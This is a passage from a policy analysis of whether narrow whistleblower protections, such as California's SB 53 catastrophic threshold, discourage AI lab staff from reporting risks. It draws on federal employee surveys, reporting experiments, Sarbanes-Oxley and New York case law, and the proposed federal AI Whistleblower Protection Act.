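The Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed civil servants about reporting since 1980. Its surveys are a useful check on the argument because the law covering these employees was already broad, so a catastrophic threshold can't explain why they stayed quiet.

In the first survey, published in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 45 per cent of about 8,600 respondents at 15 agencies said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Of those, 70 per cent had not reported it to anyone. The table compares the two most relevant reasons for not reporting across three surveys.

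| Survey | Who answered | Thought nothing would be done | Feared reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Employees who saw wrongdoing and did not report it | 53% | 19% |
| 1992 | Employees who saw wrongdoing and did not report it | 59% | 33% |
| 2010 | All respondents, about a hypothetical case | 54% | 37% (suspension, demotion or dismissal) |

These answers are a serious objection to the argument that limited protection chills reporting. If employees most often stay silent because reporting seems pointless, broader protection would not address that reason. The Board concluded after the 2010 survey that employees cared more about whether their agency would act than about any unpleasant consequences for themselves.

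The Board's figures support a weaker claim. A chart in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) shows that 62 per cent of employees thought protection from reprisal was important, against 90 per cent for seeing the problem corrected. But the detailed answers on protection in the appendix add up to only 76.9 per cent, so the 62 is probably a misprint. The shares who called each factor "very important" were similar, at 59.3 per cent for protection and 57.4 per cent for correction. Some respondents may also have found it easier to tell a government survey that their managers were useless than to admit that they were frightened. Overall, the figures suggest that expecting no action deters people at least as much as fear does, and that both are common.

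AI staff may be realistic if they expect little to come of a report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An engineer with a well-founded warning about a lawful danger could be fully protected and still reasonably wonder whether the state would act on it.

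On step 3, the surveys support the chilling argument. In 2010, the Board asked what would affect a decision to report, and more than 40,000 people answered. The top concern was having sufficient proof, at 74 per cent. Next, at 58 per cent each, were the worries that the event might not "rise to the level" of wrongdoing or danger and that it might not be serious enough. Fear of dismissal was well down the list. Early warning signs raise the same doubts about proof and seriousness, and respondents had these doubts under a law that requires neither proof nor a large number of casualties.

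A catastrophic threshold would presumably make such doubts worse, but the survey can't show by how much, because some respondents may have been wondering whether the law covered the problem and others whether it was worth anyone's time. Bigus and Momsen report that people are more likely to come forward about conduct that looks more serious, and about illegal conduct than about merely unethical conduct. Early warning signs would therefore go unreported more often than late ones under any law, and a shortage of early reports from AI labs wouldn't by itself show that SB 53 was the cause.

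There is some evidence that better protection goes with more reporting. Among federal employees who saw wrongdoing, the share who reported it rose from 30 to 50 per cent between 1983 and 1992, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). During that period Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act, which, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency, made retaliation easier to prove and gave employees more ways to get a hearing. Employees with better odds of winning a retaliation case should be more willing to report. But much else changed in those nine years, and the share of employees reporting wrongdoing who said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal also rose, from 24 to 37 per cent.

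### People who don't know the law, and people who don't care

A law's narrow scope can discourage reports only from people who have some idea of what the law covers. In 1992, 67 per cent of federal employees said they knew little or nothing about what they could do if someone retaliated against them. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes. If most AI staff have never read SB 53, its threshold is unlikely to be what stops them from reporting.

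That is probably true of many people on an ordinary day, but less true of someone with a serious worry who is thinking about her job, and who may well ask a lawyer. The notice of rights that SB 53 requires could encourage or discourage reporting. In the 2010 survey, 74 per cent of federal employees who said their agency had taught them their rights thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those who said it had not. Agencies that train people well may also treat them well, so training may not explain all of the difference. But these employees were learning about a broad law. A notice that spells out SB 53's catastrophic threshold could reassure an engineer who has found a route to a biological weapon and discourage a colleague who has found a leaky test environment.

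Other employees would report from conscience whatever the law. In 2010, 91 per cent of respondents said that danger to people's lives would be a very important reason to report, far more than for any other factor. In the invented example, these people value getting the warning out so highly that they report under every version of the law. Others would never report. The law's scope affects only the people in between, so its effect could be small if there are few of them.

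Conscience is also least likely to make people report early warning signs, because these rarely look like a danger to anyone's life. The federal figures on silence are similarly limited, because they mostly concern waste. Among employees who had seen wrongdoing in 2010, only 4.6 per cent named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious case, while 39 per cent named a badly managed programme. People who keep quiet about a wasteful contract might well speak up about a dangerous model.

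### Whether a narrow law brings better reports

The argument so far assumes that more reports are better. Defenders of narrow protection can reply that investigators have limited time, and that a law protecting every complaint will bring in so many that investigators miss the important ones.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), which combines a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment. An employer can break the law, an employee can report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. Employees differ in productivity, so a dismissal may be either revenge or an ordinary business decision. An unproductive employee who expects to lose her job therefore has a motive to invent a complaint and claim protection. The paper compares belief-based protection, which covers a reporter who could have believed the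 allegation, with fact-based protection, which is harder to get because the allegation must be true.

Belief-based protection led to more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports made each report weaker evidence of wrongdoing, so prosecutors had less reason to investigate, and more reports did not necessarily mean more investigations. This weakened the deterrent effect on employers. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

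This laboratory experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of step 2, on coverage, and it supports the step because participants reported more when protection was easier to get. It also supports the case for narrow laws, since some of the extra reports were worthless and made the good ones less useful.

A related experiment with 147 students at the University of Hamburg gives an idea of the size of the trade-off. A manager could embezzle money at a third party's expense, and an employee who saw the manager's choice could report embezzlement, truthfully or falsely. In some rounds, any report, true or false, gave the employee immunity, so the manager couldn't retaliate by taking her money. Immunity raised the willingness to report real embezzlement from 72 to 87 per cent, and to report embezzlement that hadn't happened from 13 to 31 per cent. Embezzlement fell from 41 to 24 per cent.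 By these rates, about four in five reports were true without immunity and a little under half with it.

Part of that drop in quality is good news, because managers who expected reports embezzled less, which left employees less to report truthfully. The immunity was also cruder than any real statute. Under a reasonable-belief standard, someone who knowingly makes a false report has no protection, so the experiment probably overstates how many false claims a real law would cause. In Hamburg, the employee always knew for certain whether the manager had embezzled, so no participant faced an early warning sign, which is uncertain by definition.

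The defenders also face the difficulty that a narrow scope screens reports by subject, while the problem with the false reports in these experiments was their accuracy. An engineer who expects to lose her job and wants legal protection can invent a catastrophic danger as easily as a minor one. The threshold turns away honest people who describe a modest problem accurately. It may also tempt honest staff to exaggerate, since the law protects a warning about a weak test environment only if they present it as a forecast of 50 casualties. Investigators would then receive fewer reports, with more inflated claims among them.

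Experience with financial fraud doesn't suggest that a narrow subject guarantees good reports. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin of 770 reports that whistleblowers made to outsiders between 2004 and 2014 about financial misconduct at listed American companies. Only 237 of them, or 31 per cent, were substantiated, although the subject is about as tightly defined as any in whistleblower law. Bigus and Momsen take this as a sign that weak legal standards invite unfounded claims, though an unsubstantiated report is not always a false one.

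The unemployment-benefit study also counts against the fear that stronger protection would bring a flood of baseless complaints. When retaliation cost workers less, the regulator found more violations, so at least some of the additional complaints were probably sound. The study does not show whether complaints got better or worse on average.

SB 53 also restricts the danger track to covered employees. The argument that narrower protection improves the quality of reports is stronger here than for a casualty threshold, because this restriction selects for knowledge. LawAI counts it as an advantage that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably also the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. But the restriction still leaves out well-informed contractors and software engineers who happen to notice something the safety team has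 missed.

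## How often retaliation claims succeed and why most fail

Wider protection adds few reports if the people who claim it rarely win, as in the worked example with a 5 per cent chance of success. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) measured the success rate under Sarbanes-Oxley by collecting the Labor Department's decisions from the law's first three years, more than 700 in all. Hopes for the law had been high. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, had called it "the promised land", partly because an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision.

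### Thirteen wins in 361 claims

A Sarbanes-Oxley claim goes first to an OSHA investigator. The losing side can then ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. The side that loses there can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board.

Earlier studies of employment disputes mostly used published court judgments, which cover a small and unusual fraction of cases. Moberly used freedom-of-information law to obtain OSHA's decision letters for every complaint filed between August 2002 and mid-July 2005. He took the judges' decisions up to June 2006 from their public website. Coders, mostly law students, recorded more than a hundred details of each case, including the reasons for the outcome. On a test batch of 52 letters, they agreed about 96 per cent of the time.

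OSHA's investigators decided 361 claims and found for the employee in 13, a win rate of 3.6 per cent. The judges decided 93 and found for the employee in six, or 6.5 per cent. In the financial year after the study ended, OSHA resolved another 159 claims and no employee won.

Employees lose most claims of this kind in the United States, so some of the low success rate is ordinary. The federal agency that handles discrimination complaints found for between 5 and 14 per cent of complainants in 2003–05, depending on the type of discrimination. Airline workers are a more useful comparison, because Congress copied Sarbanes-Oxley's procedure and burden of proof from an aviation safety law, and OSHA investigates claims under both. In the same years, airline workers won 19 of 194 decided claims, or 9.8 per cent. An employee-friendly burden of proof therefore can't be enough by itself, and something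 about corporate fraud claims made them harder to win than airline safety claims.

### The reasons for losing

Moberly reports that 66.7 per cent of the claims that lost at OSHA, and 95.2 per cent of those that lost before judges, failed at least partly because they fell outside the law's limits. These figures cover only losses for which the coders could identify a reason (324 at the investigation stage and 83 at the hearing stage). Some of the claims that fell outside the law's limits also failed on causation, the question of whether the report led to the punishment. Excluding those claims lowers the shares to 55 and 76 per cent, so most losing employees still never got a finding on why their employer had punished them.

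"Legal limits" also covers much more than scope. The table shows how often each reason appeared. The columns total more than 100 per cent because many decisions gave several reasons.

| Reason for the employee's loss | Investigations | Hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the 90-day filing deadline | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Employer not covered | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Report not about a protected subject | 18.2% | 24.1% |
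| Belief in a violation not reasonable | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Employee not covered | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Treatment not bad enough to count | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Report did not contribute to the employer's decision | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Employer proved it would have acted anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

The third row is scope in the strict sense. The fourth is close to it, since an employee can lose on reasonable belief by reporting something real that she mistook for a listed violation. Together they account for at most 24 per cent of losses at the investigation stage and 39 per cent at the hearing stage. The true shares are probably a little lower, because some decisions will have given both reasons.

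Employees lost about as many investigations because they missed the filing deadline as because the law didn't cover the subject of their reports, and they lost more hearings because of the deadline. Of the 28 people who lost hearings over the deadline, 13 had filed between 90 and 180 days after the employer acted. In one case, the judge dismissed the claim even though the company had agreed not to invoke the deadline while the two sides discussed a settlement.

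### Settlements and claims that drop out

Win rates leave out settlements, which were far more common than wins. Of the 491 employees who complained to OSHA, 13 won and 57 settled. If settlements count as successes, 14.2 per cent succeeded, or 16.7 per cent excluding those who withdrew or went to arbitration. The success rate was higher among the 230 employees whose cases went to judges, of whom six won and 42 settled. That is 20.9 per cent, or 35.6 per cent with the same exclusions.

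Whether a settlement is a success depends on what the employer paid, and the department refused to tell Moberly. A company may pay a large sum because it expects to lose, or a small one to avoid a hearing or a headline about fraud. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), an audit of cases closed in 2007 under all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, found that most signed settlements required the employer to pay something. OSHA had recorded 371 settlements, but GAO could confirm only 323, and several of the others were really dismissals or withdrawals. After corrections, 19 per cent of complaints had ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlement. For Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, the figure was 17 per cent, or 42 of 244.

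Settlement also changes the mix of claims left to decide. Suppose 100 employees file claims, 40 of them strong. If employers settle 30 of the strong ones, investigators decide the remaining 70 and find for 10 employees, a win rate of 14 per cent. If 30 people with weak claims also give up, the win rate rises to 25 per cent, even though the law and the investigators are the same.

Almost half of the 92 employees who withdrew Sarbanes-Oxley claims at the hearing stage said they were going to federal court, and some of them presumably had good claims. Others gave no reason or admitted that they couldn't prove retaliation. Moberly concludes that the data don't show whether employees were filing good claims or bad ones.

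Win rates also leave out people who never file, which is a bigger gap. Some employees read the statute, see that it doesn't cover their concern and say nothing. Others report and suffer for it, but don't file because a lawyer tells them the law doesn't protect them. A narrow law whose limits everyone understands could have a high win rate and still keep many people from reporting.

### Six kinds of violation

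Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The first two are broad, since nearly any dishonest scheme involves an email or a phone call. But about half of early complaints included an allegation that fitted none of the six, at least as investigators and judges described it. Among employees who lost because their activity wasn't protected, the proportion was more than three-quarters.

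Any law that protects only reports on listed subjects will produce some of these losses. One employee reported that a weapons manufacturer was releasing sludge water into the groundwater. A judge dismissed the claim because the report had nothing to do with securities or fraud. That decision is hard to fault, since the law is about corporate accounts.

Other losses are more troubling. In *Grant v. Dominion East Ohio Gas* (2005), the judge accepted that the employee had properly reported accounting irregularities, which is close to the kind of reporting Congress most wanted to protect after Enron. The employee still lost because the complaint didn't connect the irregularities to fraud against shareholders, as this reading of the law required.

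Judges disagreed about how strict to be. In *Morefield v. Exelon* (2004), one held that a report could be protected even though the money involved was about 0.0001% of the parent company's revenue. The judge reasoned that Sarbanes-Oxley exists mainly to prevent fraud, and that a trivial manipulation may expose a serious weakness in a company's controls.

The Review Board read the statute narrowly in *Platone v. FLYi* (2006). Andrea Platone, an airline manager, had reported improper reimbursements to employees and won at her hearing, but the Board reversed the decision. It held that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the six listed violations, a test it borrowed from nuclear safety cases. It also held that even mail or wire fraud counted only if it was of a kind that would harm investors. The Board didn't think a reasonable shareholder would care about a possible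 loss of $1,500.

A year later, in *Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares* (2007), the Board ruled against a bank's chief financial officer who had reported accounting errors that overstated its earnings. It held that someone with his expertise couldn't reasonably have believed the errors broke securities law. Under this approach, employees who knew more had to give more precise warnings.

By July 2007, the Board had reviewed three of the employees' six hearing wins and reversed all three because it found that the employees' conduct was not protected. Two of these cases were *Platone* and *Welch*. In the third, a stock analyst had refused to change a rating, and the Board held that refusing to do something wrong is not the same as reporting it. Moberly's win rate at the hearing stage therefore overstates how often employees kept their wins.

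Courts can also overturn a much larger verdict because of a statute's narrow scope. National Law Review describes an $11 million recovery by the former in-house lawyer of a biotechnology company, who said the company had fired him for reporting foreign bribery. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019), a federal appeals court set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley part of that verdict because the anti-bribery statute is an act of Congress, not a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. He kept most of the money, but only because the jury had also found for him under California's broader protection against firings that violate public policy.

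### Violations that have not happened yet

The financial cases that come closest to an early warning involve employees who saw a fraud coming.

In *Harvey v. Home Depot* (2006), the Review Board declined to protect an employee's concern that a practice might hurt the company's finances and that managers might then hide the damage from investors. It held that a "mere possibility" wasn't enough.

*Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008) has the clearest facts. Mark Livingston managed training at a North Carolina plant where the drug company Wyeth made a children's vaccine. He warned his superiors that the plant was falling behind on the staff training that good manufacturing practice requires, and he feared that managers would miss their deadline and then mislead regulators about it. Wyeth dismissed him, he sued, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company by two votes to one.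 Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes a violation", and the majority read the present tense to mean that the violation had to have happened already or be under way. It treated Livingston's belief that people would lie about a deadline they had not yet missed as speculation.

A vaccine regulator would especially want to receive the warning in *Livingston* on time. An engineer who worries about a leaky test environment and predicts that managers will break a safety promise and cover it up is in much the same position as the employee in that case. She knows about the weakness, but the conduct that would make it unlawful has not happened yet, so under the *Livingston* rule she would have to wait for it before her report was protected.

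The Review Board abandoned the strict approach in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). Two employees of Parexel, a company that runs drug trials, had complained that colleagues were falsifying the times at which they took blood samples. A judge had dismissed the case because the complaint wasn't about fraud on shareholders. The Board reinstated it and dropped the "definitively and specifically" test, which doesn't appear in the statute. It held that an employee needs only a reasonable belief that one of the listed violations has occurred, and that mail or wire fraud counts whether or not it harms shareholders. It also held that a warning about a future violation is protected if the employee reasonably believes, based on facts she knows, that the violation is likely.

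This is about as clean a change in scope as whistleblower law offers, because the statute's list stayed the same while the range of reports that fitted it grew a great deal. But the Board's readings bind OSHA and the department's judges, not the federal courts, where *Livingston* had been decided. Some appeals courts did follow *Sylvester*. In 2013 the Third Circuit used it to revive the claim of Jeffrey Wiest, who had questioned lavish spending on company events at Tyco Electronics. After three more years of litigation, he still lost in 2016, because the same court found no adequate link between his questions and the way Tyco had treated him.

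### Whether outcomes improved after 2011

Employees' success rates don't seem to have improved much. Moberly's follow-up study, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012), found that employees succeeded at the investigation stage 1.8 per cent of the time over the law's first decade. Vedder Price, a law firm that represents employers, counted 21 employee wins in 1,455 complaints over about the same period in its *Whistleblower Update*. The firm warned its clients that recent changes in the law would end employers' high success rate.

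OSHA's latest outcome figures cover the financial years 2018 to 2023, when it found for nine Sarbanes-Oxley complainants and dismissed 466 claims, a win rate of 1.9 per cent. That is half the rate in Moberly's census, even though the Board had adopted its generous reading well before 2018.

Another 156 complainants settled, so 20.5 per cent of all closed claims ended in a win or a settlement, compared with 14.2 per cent in the early years. More settlements without more wins is roughly what one would expect if *Sylvester* made employers more nervous about losing, because they would settle the newly viable claims before a ruling.

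Any of three other legal changes could have produced more settlements without *Sylvester*. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act doubled the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days, which by itself should have saved many claims that would previously have failed for being late. The act also made clear that Sarbanes-Oxley covers the subsidiaries of listed companies. Judges had relied on doubts about subsidiaries in about two-fifths of the hearings that employees lost because the law didn't cover their employer. In 2014, the Supreme Court extended protection to people who work for a listed company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR*.

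More of the strong claims may also have moved to federal court. Between 2018 and 2023, 89 complainants, 11 per cent of the total, moved their claims there before OSHA had decided them. If these were the best cases, OSHA's win rate would fall even as employees did better overall. OSHA publishes outcomes but not its reasons for dismissal, so the figures can't be used to check whether losses over scope became rarer. That would require repeating Moberly's coding on letters written after 2011. For now, the large widening of scope seems to have had no visible effect on the win rate and may have raised settlements a little.

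### Other federal laws and the state courts

If claims failed mainly because of what the employee reported, success rates should differ considerably between laws that cover different subjects. The table totals OSHA's figures for 2018 to 2023. The win rate is the share of decided claims that the employee won, and the last column is the share of all closed claims that ended in a win or a settlement.

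| Subject of the law | Decided claims | Employee wins | Win rate | Won or settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 475 | 9 | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Airline safety | 343 | 13 | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Environmental protection | 184 | 11 | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Nuclear safety | 93 | 2 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Rail safety | 915 | 20 | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| Trucking safety | 1,253 | 27 | 2.2% | 23.8% |
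| Workplace safety | 7,071 | 105 | 1.5% | 27.4% |
| All the laws OSHA enforces | 11,011 | 203 | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Employees rarely win under any of these statutes. The success rate under Sarbanes-Oxley is close to the average, and airline workers' old advantage has shrunk to 13 wins against nine, a gap that could easily be chance. Workplace safety claims have the lowest success rate, and safety is a subject any employee can recognise without legal training.

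The figures cover only complaints that OSHA formally opened, which inflates the success rate under some laws more than others. GAO found in its 2009 audit that investigators could turn away a defective workplace safety complaint without recording it if the complainant agreed, but had to record and dismiss a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the same defect. In two of the five regions GAO visited, investigators turned away more complaints than they investigated. The true success rate for people who complained about safety is therefore lower than the table shows.

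Poor investigation may be a common cause of failure. GAO reported that between a third and a half of the investigators who answered its survey had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley, and officials estimated that one such case took as much work as two to six workplace safety cases. The Labor Department's Inspector General later audited a year of investigations under three laws and found that about 80 per cent missed at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. An investigator who skips steps is likely to miss evidence of retaliation, which hurts the employee, who bears the first burden of proof.

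In *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, Modesitt (2013) studied state court cases because they differ as much as possible from Sarbanes-Oxley claims, which go through OSHA. Many state laws protect reports of a wide range of wrongdoing, and the judges are independent of any agency. Modesitt searched a commercial database for the first quarter of 2012 and found 34 opinions that dealt with the substance of a whistleblower's claim. Employees had won three (9 per cent) at trial or in an administrative hearing, employers had won 26, and five were still undecided. Excluding the undecided cases, employees won about 10 per cent.

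Employees in this sample lost most often on causation and seldom on coverage. Fifteen opinions analysed causation, and in 13 of those the trial court had ruled against the employee without a trial. Modesitt thinks that in six of the 13 the judge had decided questions of fact that belonged to a jury, so the claims may have been stronger than the results suggest. She was struck that employees did about as badly under broad laws as those in Moberly's study did under a narrow one, and suggested that whistleblowers' win rates might stay low whatever reason courts give.

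Thirty-four opinions from three months is a thin basis for that. Most came from appeals courts, so they over-represent cases that someone thought worth appealing, and Modesitt doesn't present them as a representative sample. The win rate also depends heavily on how far the cases counted had progressed. In this sample, employees won three of the seven claims that reached a trial or hearing. An older study of California jury verdicts from 1998 and 1999, which both Moberly and Modesitt cite, found that whistleblowers won 63 per cent. Those claimants had already survived every attempt to have their cases thrown out.

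### Scope, proof and weak claims

Moberly's figures allow a rough estimate of how much narrow scope lowered employees' win rate. At the investigation stage, employees won 13 of the 121 cases that turned only on causation, or 10.7 per cent. That rate is also the best counterpart to the worked example's chance of winning if the law covers the report. Up to 77 other claims failed on the subject of the report or on reasonable belief. If those claims had passed both tests and succeeded at the same rate, employees would have won about eight more cases, and the overall win rate would have risen from 3.6 to 5.8 per cent. This overestimates the effect, because some of those claims would also have failed on the deadline or for another reason.

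The same calculation gives a different result for hearings, where only nine cases were decided purely on causation and employees won five. Applying that rate to up to 32 more claims would have raised the win rate from 6.5 per cent to about a quarter. Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they were probably unusually strong. But the difference is what the worked example would predict, because scope matters more when claimants have better odds of winning.

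At the stage where most Sarbanes-Oxley claims end, the law's limited scope probably accounts for a fifth or a quarter of the losses, and lack of proof for rather more. This fits the state cases, the uniformly low success rates under OSHA's other laws, and the lack of a jump in wins after *Sylvester*. Scope matters more on appeal, since the Review Board had reviewed three employee wins by mid-2007 and reversed all of them on scope grounds.

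It is hardest to estimate how many claims failed because they were weak. OSHA attributed the early results to employees testing the outer limits of a new law. Moberly responds that losses on legal grounds should then have become rarer as lawyers learned those limits, but OSHA relied on legal grounds more over time. His response is only partly convincing, because the Board was narrowing the law's scope in 2006, and a claim that looked sound when the employee filed it could look weak by the time of the decision. Failures to prove causation are just as hard to interpret, because the records look the same whether the company fired a poor performer or the investigator never interviewed a witness who could have shown otherwise. OSHA cited the employee's misconduct in 48 per cent of the cases it decided against employees on causation alone, but an employer that had retaliated would also allege misconduct.

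Counting lost claims may still understate how much a statute's scope affects reporting. An employee deciding whether to speak up can't know how her employer will explain her dismissal or how diligent her investigator will be, and she can meet a filing deadline by being prompt. Whether the law covers the subject of her report is the one thing she or a lawyer can check before she says anything. In 2009, someone with Livingston's worry could have learned in an hour that, in the states the Fourth Circuit covers, the law wouldn't protect her until the violation had begun.

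## Laws that protect warnings of public danger

Mark Livingston worried about the safety of a children's vaccine, but he sued under a law about corporate fraud, so the court asked whether anyone had committed fraud yet. A law that protected warnings of danger would have suited him better. Federal civil servants have had one since 1978, and private employees in New York have had a version since 1984. Both laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers borrows.

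### New York's double test

From 1984 until January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law protected employees who disclosed a practice that broke a law, rule or regulation, but only if the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section didn't protect employees who disclosed a dangerous practice that was legal.

The courts took the first requirement literally. Bordell worked at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, which General Electric ran for the federal government, and said the company had dismissed him for reporting that workers might have received too much radiation. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court ruled against him, holding that an employee had to prove an actual violation and that a reasonable belief in one was not enough. This rule is especially hard on people who report safety problems, because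 the person who first suspects an overexposure often lacks the measurements that would prove it, while the employer has them.

The second requirement excluded most financial wrongdoing. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), an employee had complained of fraudulent billing, and the same court held that the statute did not cover this violation because it posed no danger to public health or safety. In 2006 the legislature added health-care fraud to the protected subjects but left out other frauds.

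The court relaxed the law slightly in *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014). A senior manager at an organisation for disabled people had told public agencies about falsified medication records and poor fire safety. The court let her sue even though her legal complaint didn't name the laws her employer had allegedly broken, but she still had to prove an actual violation to win.

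This statute would have been of almost no use to an engineer at a New York AI lab in 2021, because it required a violation of law and very few laws governed AI. SB 53's danger track requires no violation, but it sets a much higher bar for the danger, which must be a possible catastrophe.

### The 2022 amendment

New York rewrote section 740, effective 26 January 2022. The law now protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An honest mistake no longer defeats the claim. Bordell would have had a good case under this version.

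The amendment also made many other changes. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects a report whether or not reporting was part of the employee's job. Claimants have two years to sue instead of one, can ask for a jury, and can win punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The amendment also ended a rule that made people who sued under the law give up their other claims over the same retaliation.

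The 2022 change to section 740 is probably the most relevant one any state has made for testing whether a broader danger clause brings in more warnings. No published study appears to have counted claims under the section before and after the change, let alone the reports that employees made to managers or regulators. Employees sue in the ordinary courts, so no agency like OSHA logs every complaint. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because the wider scope, the longer deadline or the prospect of punitive damages could each have caused a rise in claims.

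A researcher could use claims in New Jersey, where the general whistleblower law has protected reasonable belief since 1986, to estimate what would have happened in New York without the amendment. New York's health workers have had a separate law based on reasonable belief since 2002, so the amendment changed less for a nurse than for a factory inspector. A researcher could also check whether warnings rose more among the workers who gained more protection.

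### How judges weigh a danger

The Whistleblower Protection Act never had New York's double test, and a reasonable belief is enough. But Congress didn't define "substantial" or "specific", so judges had to. Until 2012, almost all appeals under the Act went to one court, the Federal Circuit.

Its leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In December 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force was too small and that accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior put her on leave within days and dismissed her in July 2004.

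The Merit Systems Protection Board first treated her remarks as a disagreement about staffing policy. In 2008 the Federal Circuit sent the case back. The Board had asked whether reasonable people could debate the staffing decision, and the court held that this test applies to claims of gross mismanagement, not to warnings of danger. The distinction matters for AI because reasonable people can debate nearly every safety decision at a lab.

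In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court set out what judges should consider instead:

- How likely is the harm? A danger that could do harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" gets no protection.
- How soon could it happen? Harm in the near future points to a specific danger far more than harm in the distant future.
- How bad would it be?

Likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is specific, and severity determines whether it is substantial. The court held that Chambers had made a protected disclosure, and in January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate her, six and a half years after it had dismissed her.

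In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a psychologist at a federal prison camp warned that the camp lacked proper arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. Unlike Chambers, the psychologist could not point to accidents that had already happened, and the Federal Circuit found the danger too speculative. The missing arrangements look like a textbook early warning sign, since the weakness is plain before any harm occurs.

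Robert MacLean's case is somewhere in between. In 2003 MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight long-distance flights to save money on hotels, shortly after it had briefed them about a hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and the agency dropped the plan. No harm had occurred, but the flights, the dates and the threat were all definite. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the government's main defence, that secrecy rules barred the disclosure. The Court did not have to decide whether the danger was "substantial and specific", but MacLean's warning seems to fit those words about as well as any forecast could.

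These cases support defenders of the federal wording on one point. Sayidali and colleagues correctly say that courts have never read the wording to require a catastrophe. A rise in traffic accidents was serious enough to qualify. Judges have instead been strict about evidence and timing.

### The exceptions that Congress removed

For most of the law's history, a civil servant with a serious and well-supported warning could still lose because of who had heard it or why she had given it. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" on the listed subjects, but in the 1990s the Federal Circuit began to make exceptions:

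- *Horton v. Department of the Navy* (1995) left out complaints made to the wrongdoers themselves.
- *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998) left out reports that an employee makes as part of her normal duties.
- *LaChance v. White* (1999) presumed that officials do their jobs properly, and required "irrefragable proof" to the contrary.
- *Meuwissen v. Department of the Interior* (2000) left out information that was already public.

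In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), the court confirmed the exceptions for normal duties and for complaints to a supervisor about that supervisor's own conduct.

The *Willis* rule did the most damage to safety reporting. It didn't protect a safety inspector who reported a hazard, because reporting hazards was her job, but a clerk who happened to notice the same hazard might have had a claim. At an AI lab, the rule would leave the whole safety team unprotected.

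The Government Accountability Project counted three wins and more than 200 losses on the merits for employees in that court between 1994 and 2012. The count comes from a campaign group, and a low success rate is normal for employees who have already lost once, because appeals courts defer to the body that heard the evidence. Even so, this record would not reassure a civil servant who asked a lawyer about her chances.

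Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. A disclosure no longer loses protection because the employee made it to a supervisor or a participant in the wrongdoing, because someone had already revealed the information, or because of the employee's motive. Substantial evidence is now enough to overcome the presumption that officials behave properly. The act also restored protection for reports made as part of an employee's normal duties, but it required stronger proof of reprisal in those cases. In 2017, Congress limited that stricter test to employees whose main function is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. Congress did not change the phrase "substantial and specific danger," so the factors from *Chambers* still apply.

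Congress has also extended the danger clause beyond the civil service. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 defence act that protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, including when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law covers Pentagon contractors. As worded, these laws may already protect some staff at AI labs that sell to the government, even if the danger they report breaks no law. It is uncertain how courts would treat a danger unrelated to the federal contract.

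### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republican senators and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, not only frontier AI developers. A hospital technician worried about a diagnostic system could use it, as could an engineer at OpenAI.

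The bill covers three subjects. The first is a breach of federal law connected with AI. The second is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The third adds to the borrowed phrase, covering any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

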